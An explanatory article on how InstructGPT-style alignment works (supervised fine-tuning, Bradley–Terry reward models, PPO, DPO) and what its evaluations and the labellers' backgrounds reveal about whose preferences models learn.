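# Strengths and weaknesses of InstructGPT-style alignment

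## How does InstructGPT-style training work?

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI published in 2022. Its training method set the pattern for turning a text predictor into an assistant. People write example answers and compare the model's own answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers had already used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on simulated robots and Atari games, and then on narrow language tasks such as summarising. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to almost anything OpenAI's customers typed in. Nearly half of those prompts asked for a piece of writing, and the rest ranged from factual questions to brainstorming and chat. InstructGPT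 was built from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in three sizes with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network).

### Why a text predictor does not follow instructions

GPT-3 is a base model, which means it has only learned to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. This objective does not involve a user, so the model treats a prompt as the start of a document and produces a likely continuation.

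The likely continuation of a prompt quite often isn't an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, gives the simplest example: a base model may follow a quiz question with "What is the capital of Italy?", because quiz questions on the web usually come in lists. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. When they asked about the purpose of a list in a few lines of Python, it wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. They chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 does answer the Python question about half the time.

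GPT-3 could already answer questions, but users had to write the prompt as a document in which an answer comes next, for example by listing a few questions with their answers and then adding a new question. This technique, called few-shot prompting, works but takes effort from the user. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, trace the problem to the mismatch between continuing a static document and doing what a user wants at that moment. Adding more text and parameters doesn't remove the mismatch, because the model is still trained to continue documents.

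### Step one: imitating example answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, called labellers, to write and judge answers. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labellers write good answers to prompts, and the base model trains on the results. It still learns by next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of documents.

The training set had 12,725 prompts. Labellers wrote 11,295 of them and customers only 1,430, because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which didn't follow them. Labellers therefore made up the first batch, some from scratch and some modelled on the uses that applicants for OpenAI's service had described. OpenAI trained an early model on this material and put it on a public test page, and the prompts that customers typed there supplied most of the data for the later steps. The prompts were somewhat less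 varied than one might expect from the total, because the team built several training examples from a single instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. The answers were short, and half of those for labeller-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

The team trained for 16 passes over the data, although the model's ability to predict unseen example answers began to worsen after the first pass. The extra passes still produced answers that labellers liked better. Matching example answers token by token is evidently a loose stand-in for writing good ones, which may be one reason two more steps follow. Srivastava and Aggarwal argue more generally that imitation doesn't directly optimise qualities of a whole response, such as helpfulness or truth. There is also a practical reason for the later steps, since judging two answers is often easier than writing an expert one, as Rafailov, Sharma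 and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

### Step two: predicting which answer people prefer

In the next step, labellers judge answers written by the model. For each of 33,207 prompts, a labeller saw between four and nine answers, gave each a mark from 1 to 7, and then ranked them from best to worst. Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of K answers produces K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers yield 6 and nine yield 36.

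Ouyang and colleagues used the comparisons to train a reward model. They took a GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer so that it takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the reward. They used this reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT, because training a 175-billion-parameter version was less stable and would have needed far more computing.

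Labellers never supply such a number, though. They only say which answer is better, so something has to connect scores to choices. That is the job of the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

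The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the labeller is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either answer. The predicted chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73% with a gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3.

Training then looks for scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Take a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, drawn from the set of comparisons D, and write r_w and r_l for the scores that the reward model r_θ gives the two answers (θ stands for its parameters). The loss on that pair is

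$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

and training minimises its average, taken first over all the pairs from one prompt and then over the prompts. Suppose that the model scores one answer a full point above another. If the labeller agreed, that pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the labeller preferred the other answer, it adds 1.31. Most of the pressure therefore falls on pairs that the model has in the wrong order, and pairs that it already separates widely in the right order hardly count.

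When the team shuffled all the pairs together and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in as many as eight pairs. Grouping all the pairs from one prompt into a single example prevented the overfitting. It also required much less computation, since the model had to process each answer only once.

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that every answer has a single score on a shared scale, and that labellers' choices are noisy measurements of the gap between two scores. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, even if their actual preferences don't fit that pattern. It also has no term for who is judging. Only the gaps matter, so adding the same amount to every answer's score for a prompt changes no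 prediction, and the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged 0.

### Step three: training against the reward model

The last step uses 31,144 prompts, all from customers, and no new human judgements. The language model being trained is now called the policy, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Here that means a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. In each episode, the policy receives a prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, so the policy answered each prompt about eight times.

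Text is made of discrete tokens, so the score's gradient can't be passed back through the words, and training uses reinforcement learning instead. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), keeps a second network that estimates how much reward to expect. PPO makes an answer's tokens more probable if the reward exceeds this estimate and less probable if it falls short. "Proximal" refers to a limit on each update: PPO gives no further credit for moving a token's probability more than 20% away from its value when the policy wrote the answer.

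What the policy trains to maximise is this:

$$E_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\phi}\left[r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi(x)\right]$$

Here π_φ is the policy and π_start is the model it was initialised from. The first term is the reward model's score, averaged over the policy's answers. Maximising it alone would favour any text that scores well, including text unlike anything the labellers compared.

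The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from where it started. The logarithm measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. Averaged over the policy's own answers, it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero when the two are identical. The weight β sets the strength of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, so an answer that the policy has made a thousand times more probable loses only about 0.14 points of reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy close to the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

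The third term is plain next-token prediction on GPT-3's original training text. It has a weight of γ = 27.8 and is meant to limit the loss of performance on other tasks. The team used eight pieces of this text for every episode. They call the version with this term PPO-ptx and the version without it (γ = 0) PPO. "InstructGPT" normally means PPO-ptx.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the starting model separately from the step-one model, with two passes over the example answers instead of 16 and with 10% of the original training text mixed in. Researchers can also repeat steps two and three by collecting comparisons on the newest policy, fitting a new reward model and training again. Ouyang and colleagues did a little of this, but most of their comparisons were between answers from supervised models.

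### The ideal solution, and two shortcuts

Leave out the pretraining term, and the best possible policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. To prove that π* is optimal, we can rewrite the average reward minus the penalty for any one prompt as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and π*. The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π*.

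The ideal policy takes the starting model's probabilities and multiplies each by exp(reward/β). An answer that the starting model could never write stays impossible, and every other answer becomes more or less likely depending on its score. With β = 1, scoring one point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's odds against it by 2.7. With InstructGPT's β = 0.02, the factor is e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the ideal policy nearly always gives the answer with the highest score, however unlikely that answer was to begin with. A run of 256,000 episodes presumably stops far short of this. If so, the limited length of training kept InstructGPT close to its starting model at least as much as the penalty did.

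Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to use a reward model. The unchanged language model writes n answers to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This needs no reinforcement learning, but each reply takes n times as much computation to generate. Best-of-n also stays close to the starting model. It can't make any answer more than n times as probable as before, so its KL divergence from that model is at most log n, or about 2.8 for n = 16. Under the PPO objective with β = 0.02, by contrast, one extra point of reward is enough to offset a divergence of 50.

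Rafailov and colleagues found another shortcut by running the formula for the ideal policy backwards. If a reward determines a best policy, then a policy implies a reward, namely β log(π*/π_start) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The Bradley–Terry model only looks at gaps, so the constant cancels. Putting the implied reward into the loss from step two gives

$$-E_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

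Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It uses no separate reward model and no PPO. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as PPO or better at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption unchanged.

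### Current practice

Developers still build on these steps, but human comparisons are now only one of several sources of feedback. Much of the judging has passed to AI feedback, in which a language model compares or marks answers in place of a labeller. For tasks with a checkable result, developers can use verifiable rewards, where a program marks the answer, for instance by running tests on code or matching the final answer to a maths problem. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a fully open pipeline that runs from SFT through DPO to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Much of its preference data involved no labellers. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the DPO pairs count a large model's answer as better than a tiny model's, and GPT-4.1 judged others. *DeepSeek-V4*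 (2026) reports using rules and test cases wherever they work. For everything else, its developers dropped the single-number reward model and had the policy itself grade answers against a rubric, with only a small set of human annotations. The chip company NVIDIA has kept more of the older method. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) still draws on public collections of human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes repeated rounds of RLHF for chat, and also uses best-of-n to pick the example answers for SFT. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combines the two kinds of reward in one training run, which sends each answer either to a checking program or to a reward model. The KL penalty has also become optional, and the five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) had none.

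## What did training on human preferences improve?

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT mainly by asking labellers which answers they preferred. The test prompts came from customers who had not contributed to the training data. Labellers scored and ranked the answers as they had for the training data, and ticked boxes for specific faults such as invented facts. The team compared most models with the 175-billion-parameter SFT model, which they chose because its performance was near the middle of the range.

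### Which answers labellers preferred

Labellers preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers in 85 ± 3% of comparisons.

Labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt in 71 ± 4% of comparisons. This is a fairer test than a comparison with plain GPT-3, which often doesn't answer at all. Two of the researchers each spent an hour writing few-shot prompts, and the team used the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest.

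The 1.3B InstructGPT model is not more capable than the 175B GPT-3. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most sensible continuation of a short description, it scored 55% and GPT-3 scored 78%. Labellers, however, judged how well an answer served the request, which gives a model that tries to answer a large advantage over one that continues the prompt with more questions.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether public data would have worked as well. FLAN and T0 are large collections of existing language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with an instruction added to each. They trained the 175B GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and the T0 model 79 ± 4%. The FLAN and T0 models also lost clearly to the SFT model, which had learned from fewer than 13,000 prompts. This is probably because public collections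 favour tasks that a program can mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The test prompts probably favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its earlier versions. The team therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, which read more like documents to continue, such as an unfinished list of film ideas, or a few labelled tweets followed by an unlabelled one. The results hardly changed, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse. The team left few-shot GPT-3 out of this round because the prompts already suited GPT-3. InstructGPT also kept its lead among labellers who had produced none of the training data.

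In all of these tests, though, the judges were labellers, not the people who wrote the prompts. They saw only the text of each prompt and had to guess what its author wanted. They marked the intent as unclear for 7.9% of the test prompts, and may have guessed wrong on others that looked clear. A customer who asks for an advert presumably cares whether it sells, but an 85% win rate doesn't measure that, or how much better the winning answer was.

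### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

In closed-domain tasks, such as summarizing a pasted article, the prompt supplies all the information the answer should contain. InstructGPT included invented content in 21% of its answers on these tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

For questions without a source text, the team used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Automatic scoring showed a larger gain, from 25% to 69% for the 175B models with a plain question-and-answer prompt, but Owain Evans and Stephanie Lin, two of the benchmark's creators, told the team that these scores overstated it. TruthfulQA's creators had also chosen some questions because GPT-3 got them wrong. On the remaining questions, the gain was a couple of percentage points smaller but still significant.

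Unlike the other models trained with PPO, the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 of the same size. Labellers still preferred its answers to those of the 175B GPT-3, so an answer that people like better isn't necessarily more truthful.

Larger InstructGPT models also had problems with truthfulness. When researchers asked the 175B model why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. The researchers suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them. The model could also hedge when the answer was obvious. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that this came from their instructions to labellers to reward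 humility about what one knows.

Whether InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 depended on the instructions in the prompt. The team gave the models the openings of sentences, many of them rude or violent, and an automatic scorer rated the continuations. When the prompt asked for a polite and respectful continuation, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. Human raters found the same pattern. When the prompt asked for offensive language, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3. So training made the model better at following instructions, and less toxic only when the instructions asked for that. On customers' prompts, sexual content, violent content and slurs against protected groups were too rare for the team to find a significant difference.

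Training on human preferences did not reduce measured bias. The two bias tests use paired sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she". The score is the entropy of the probabilities a model assigns to the two versions, which is 1 bit when they are equally probable and 0.47 when the split is 90 to 10. Lower entropy counts as more bias. The 175B InstructGPT averaged 0.74 on one test and 0.41 on the other, almost the same as GPT-3. Asking it to be respectful lowered these scores to 0.70 and 0.24, which counts as more bias. The measure is crude because it ignores which version the model favours, so a model that strongly favoured "she" for every mechanic would look as biased as one that strongly favoured "he".

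### Cost and transfer

Aligning the 175B model took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3. SFT used 4.9 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day) and PPO-ptx used 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. That conclusion rests on labellers' preferences, and the computing figures don't include the labellers' pay.

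*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 announcement of the models, argues that the training was too limited to teach the model much that was new, so it mostly "unlocked" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users had struggled to bring out with prompts.

InstructGPT often followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs, even though about 96% of its fine-tuning data was English and very little of it concerned code. It responded to a French request for a story about a time-travelling frog with a story in French. A Swedish version also produced a story, but mostly in English, with the Swedish word for "frog" left in. Asked about a list in a Python program, InstructGPT gave a direct but not fully correct explanation. GPT-3 had presumably learned its French and Python in pretraining and picked up the habit of answering from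 the labellers. The evidence is thin, however, because the team chose these prompts to show the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurs.

### Demonstrations or comparisons?

Most of the results so far reflect the combined effect of training on example answers and on comparisons. The SFT model, which was trained only on example answers, helps to separate the two. Labellers preferred the SFT model to GPT-3, with or without a few-shot prompt, and preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time, so both stages of training helped.

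It is hard to divide the credit more exactly between supervised fine-tuning and preference training, because win rates can't simply be added or subtracted. The SFT model beat the T0 model about 73% of the time. If every model had a fixed quality on a single scale, as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, InstructGPT would then have beaten T0 in 88% of comparisons, but the measured figure was 79 ± 4%. Differences between the sets of comparisons might explain part of that gap, but the gap is still a reason not to subtract one win rate from another.

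OpenAI also published scores for all three models on four narrower measures:

| Measure | GPT-3 | SFT model | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented content in closed-domain answers (lower is better) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Toxicity score, when told to be respectful (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Suitable for a customer assistant (higher is better) | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

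Example answers alone account for nearly all of the fall in toxicity and about three quarters of the gain in suitability. They did nothing for TruthfulQA, where the whole improvement came with the later stages. On invented content the later stages undid some of the progress, and the rate more than doubled from the SFT model to InstructGPT. (InstructGPT's rate here is a little lower than the 21% in the paper.)

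Length may be part of the explanation. Most of the example answers were very short, so the SFT model probably learned to write short answers, which leave less room for made-up claims. Ouyang and colleagues suspected something similar in the toxicity test, where the SFT model was the least toxic but labellers liked its continuations least. They thought many of those continuations might be very short or broken.

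The SFT model is also a slightly unfair test of what demonstrations can do, because few of its training prompts came from customers. Some of InstructGPT's lead may therefore come from training on more customer prompts. A cleaner experiment would have included a model for which labellers spent their ranking hours writing more example answers to customers' prompts.

### What the preference stage adds in newer models

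Reports on open models from 2025 and 2026 often give scores after each stage of training. They test preference training in general more than human preferences, because language models now do much of the judging. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, describe two models from a group of Swiss public institutions. The team trained them with SFT, then with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers, and then with DPO on pairs that a language model had judged. These are the average scores, in per cent:

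| Model and benchmarks | After SFT | After RL | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, used during development | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| 8B, held out | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| 70B, used during development | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| 70B, held out | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

On the benchmarks the team tracked during development, DPO added 5.5 points to the smaller model's score and 5.9 to the larger one's, more than RL had added. Chat scores rose by 8.7 and 25.9 points in tests such as AlpacaEval, where language models judge the responses. Tool-use scores rose by about 13 points for both models.

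The gains shrink to 2.4 and 0.7 points on six benchmarks kept out of development, and most of the 2.4 comes from one test, AGIEval. The held-out set contains no chat or tool-use tests, which explains some of the difference. But the gap also appears in maths, where development scores rose by 4.1 and 4.8 points, while scores on the only held-out maths test in English rose by 1.6 for the 8B model and fell by 3.8 for the 70B. The development averages probably overstate the gains from the preference stage.

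*EngGPT2* (2026) reports a larger effect on reasoning. SFT raised the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, only from 50.4 to 50.7, and a preference stage then raised it to 57.3. On the 2026 AIME, a school mathematics competition, the score rose from 53 to 70. The AIME has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of about five correct answers.

Figures like these describe one stage in one training sequence. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so its apparent effect may depend on what came before. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) accounts for this by comparing five sequences: SFT alone, and SFT followed by DPO, by RL, or by both in either order. Model developers' reports usually cover only the sequence that led to the released model.

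It's also unclear how much of these gains came from judgements of quality. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) took an 8B model that had already been through SFT and trained it with DPO on pairs that needed no judge, because a 3B model's answer always counted as better than a 1.5B model's. This raised the average over 11 benchmarks by about 6 points, roughly what Apertus gained from judged pairs on its development benchmarks. Both models that wrote the answers were smaller than the one in training, so it wasn't just copying a stronger model. A higher benchmark average after preference training is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned what people want. *Ministral 3* (2026) looked at human preferences more directly. Its developers used a reward model to compare pairs of fresh answers from the model in training, and found that training on these comparisons matched people's preferences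 significantly better than SFT alone or DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

Some abilities hardly improve during preference training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested the public checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on recalling information from earlier in the prompt. The base model failed 194 out of 400 times, compared with 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL.

Preference training can also correct problems introduced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). After SFT, the Arabic-centred models in *Jais 3* (2026) got stuck repeating themselves in 13.8% of outputs on average. A short round of preference training designed to fix this cut the rate to 1.2%.

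Practitioners mostly value the preference stage for style. According to *What Broke & Why*, it shapes taste well and correctness poorly, and developers of reasoning and agent models often skip it. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses RLHF as the last of eight stages, for open-ended answers that no program can check. The maths gains in Apertus and EngGPT2 look like counterexamples, though some of them may come from fewer answers breaking down halfway. In the 70B Apertus model, the share of degenerate outputs fell from 10.6% to 3.3% during DPO, which could account for much of its 5.9-point gain. In the 8B model it fell only from 1.7% to 0.6%, so most of that model's 5.5-point gain must have come from something else.

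## Whose preferences does the model learn?

The human preferences used to train InstructGPT were the choices of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to this particular group of people, who were doing a paid job under written instructions, and not to human values in general.

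### The forty labellers

Candidates took a four-part screening test. They flagged sensitive text, ranked several model answers to the same prompt, wrote their own answers to sensitive prompts, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers also did the flagging and ranking, and looked for candidates who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. They scored the written answers out of 7 and looked for an average of 6. These cutoffs were soft, and the final choice was subjective.

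The team wanted labellers who could together recognise offence against many kinds of people. For legal reasons, it could not hire by demographic criteria, so it used the question about cultural groups instead.

Agreeing with the researchers 75% of the time is a fairly high cutoff for rankings. The labellers who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and researchers on an earlier OpenAI summarising project agreed with one another 73% of the time. If the tasks are comparable, a candidate had to match the researchers about as well as researchers match each other. The cutoff selects for careful people, but also for people who already share the researchers' taste.

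Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary, anonymous survey. 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and the rest came from seven other countries, including Albania, Brazil and Zimbabwe. The nationality percentages fit 18 answers, so 22% means four people. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nobody was 65 or older. All but two had a university degree. Roughly half the team didn't reply, so the full group could look rather different. The survey also doesn't show how many comparisons each person made.

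### Instructions, customers and the waitlist

The labellers had to follow instructions rather than their own taste. The researchers wrote these instructions, revised them as the project went on, and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. For the final evaluations, for instance, they asked labellers not to assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" means the US president. An American labeller who follows that rule records OpenAI's preference, which may differ from their own. InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball may also reflect OpenAI's instructions.

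Customers supplied most of the prompts. The customer prompts used to train the reward model averaged 5.35 per customer, which implies about 5,000 customers, so many more people shaped the prompts than judged the answers. The customers were also unrepresentative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards people the employees knew.

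Customers and the people who use their products can also want different things. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a company that wants users to spend as long as possible on its platform.

### What the held-out tests show

OpenAI ran two tests of whether its results depended on these particular labellers. One used new labellers who had neither produced training data nor taken the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did, so it is unlikely that the model had merely learned the quirks of 40 people. But plain GPT-3 is easy to beat for any model that tries to answer. Comparing two competent answers that differ in tone or politics would have been a harder test.

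The other test used only the original labellers. The team split them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups' comparisons, and used them to predict the fifth group's choices. The reward models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the left-out group's choices correctly, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for labellers whose data they had trained on. Guessing would be right half the time, so the reward models' advantage over guessing was about an eighth smaller for the labellers left out of training.

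That is a small loss, but the people in the fifth group had passed the same test of agreement with the same researchers and worked under the same instructions as the other four groups. The new hires in the first test had not been screened but came from the same vendors, and they agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did (77.3% against 72.6%). The two results support a claim about English-speaking contractors on these platforms but provide very little evidence about anyone else.

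### Comparing models with populations

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of respondents who chose it. The match was poor, and some models trained on human feedback leaned to the left. People over 65 were among the groups whose views the models matched worst. The comparison can't show what caused a mismatch, so it can't establish whether the age of OpenAI's labellers contributed to this one.

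Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, applied the same idea to seven open reward models. Each model scored every option for a question, and Elle turned the scores into probabilities using the exponential formula from the Bradley–Terry model. Elle then measured how closely these probabilities matched the answers of 60 demographic groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

The choice of reward model mattered most. The overall match with respondents in PRISM, an international dataset described below, ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across models. But on OpinionQA the seven reward models largely matched the same groups better, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The best match was with people from the American South who had less formal education. Adding a description of a target group to the prompt didn't reliably move the scores towards that group.

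The surprising result about the South may have a simple explanation. A reward model that scores all the options about equally produces nearly flat probabilities, which are closest to the answers of whichever group is most evenly spread across the options. Several reward models could therefore match the same groups best without having learned anything about them.

Averages can also hide opposing biases. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 27 reward models on pairs of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. The leading models scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher for race and religion, but the stereotypical one higher for gender and profession. These biases cancelled out, so the overall score was near zero.

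An obvious remedy for a narrow group of labellers is to ask more kinds of people. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does this by recording conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models, along with the participants' ratings and backgrounds. However, people can only choose among the answers they see. For example, some people struggling with a loss would want comfort that draws on their faith, and others would want secular advice. If the model only writes secular answers, labellers won't reveal that difference, however many answers they rank.

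In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed that this happens in practice. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and picked the best of four answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Participants' choices placed them on two scales from the World Values Survey, one from traditional and religious to secular values, and the other from concern with economic and physical security to self-expression.

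In every country, people's choices spread widely around the middle of both scales. The English answers of 21 language models were almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, where only 41% of people's positions fell. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Some of the spread among people must be noise, because each person's position on a scale rests on about seven choices, but noise wouldn't put all 21 models on the same side.

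Zhang and colleagues then tried to train models towards each end of the two scales. Standard methods mostly failed with PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 different models. They worked much better when the candidate answers came from a single model that was asked for four responses with diverse values. That request also raised the share of answer sets containing a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

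The same limit presumably applied to InstructGPT, because most of the answers that labellers compared came from models trained on the labellers' own examples.

Newer datasets are meant to improve both the mix of people and the range of answers they choose from. Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, turned answers from an international values survey into about 500,000 synthetic preference examples for 20 countries. Training on these brought models closer to a target country's survey profile, with up to 27.7% less error than strong baselines. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan also judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values. The survey respondents never compared any chatbot answers, so PLURAL relies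 on a model to infer which answer their values would favor for, say, a request for career advice.

### Dialects

Preferences about language, like preferences about values, can exclude people. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) found in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that alignment training created gaps in how well models handle different English dialects and reflect opinions from different countries, although it improved their performance in several other languages.

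In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the training stage at which this happens. They wrote 287 requests in several varieties of English and in Standard American English, and gave them to ten series of open models whose developers had released a checkpoint after each stage. Their measure is 1 if the replies differ between varieties as much as the requests do, and 0 if the replies don't differ at all.

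The base version of OLMo 2 7B scored 0.171 for British spelling, and this fell to 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO. Its score for the grammar of African American English was only 0.022, and this fell to almost zero after SFT. The model still produced many of these features when a user asked for them, but it no longer did so by default.

Training therefore appeared to treat everyone alike, moving all replies towards Standard English. Kou and colleagues also examined how DPO had changed the probabilities of replies. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in Standard English, and measured how much DPO had favoured the one in the user's variety. After they adjusted for length and for how likely each reply already was, DPO favoured matching the user more for British and Australian spelling than for African American English and Singlish in all ten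 series.

They chose this analysis after seeing some of the data. Their preregistered analysis pointed the same way in nine out of ten series, but was statistically clear in only two. The ranking of varieties by prestige was already present in the base model, before any preference training.

### Labellers or pretraining text?

That last finding suggests a rival explanation for much of this section, which is that a model's leanings might come from its pretraining text and have little to do with labellers. The dialect results fit this explanation quite well. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in OLMo 2 7B's preference data showed signs of dialect, so the judges rarely had a chance to reward or punish it. For Olmo 3, one of the ten series, much of the preference data involved no labellers.

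The best evidence for the rival explanation comes from reward models, which are supposed to contain only people's preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one pair trained by the same developer on the same preference data, the Gemma version gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom". The pattern held across 54 versions of the question, with Llama reward models ranking words about individual achievement higher and Gemma ones ranking words about relationships higher. The pretrained models they were built on showed the same split in their word probabilities.

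Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma model, with identical settings and data. On a set of about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preferences. Even then, a gap remained between reward models built on Qwen, another model family, and the other two. An outside team's two reward models still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preferences, though that team used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

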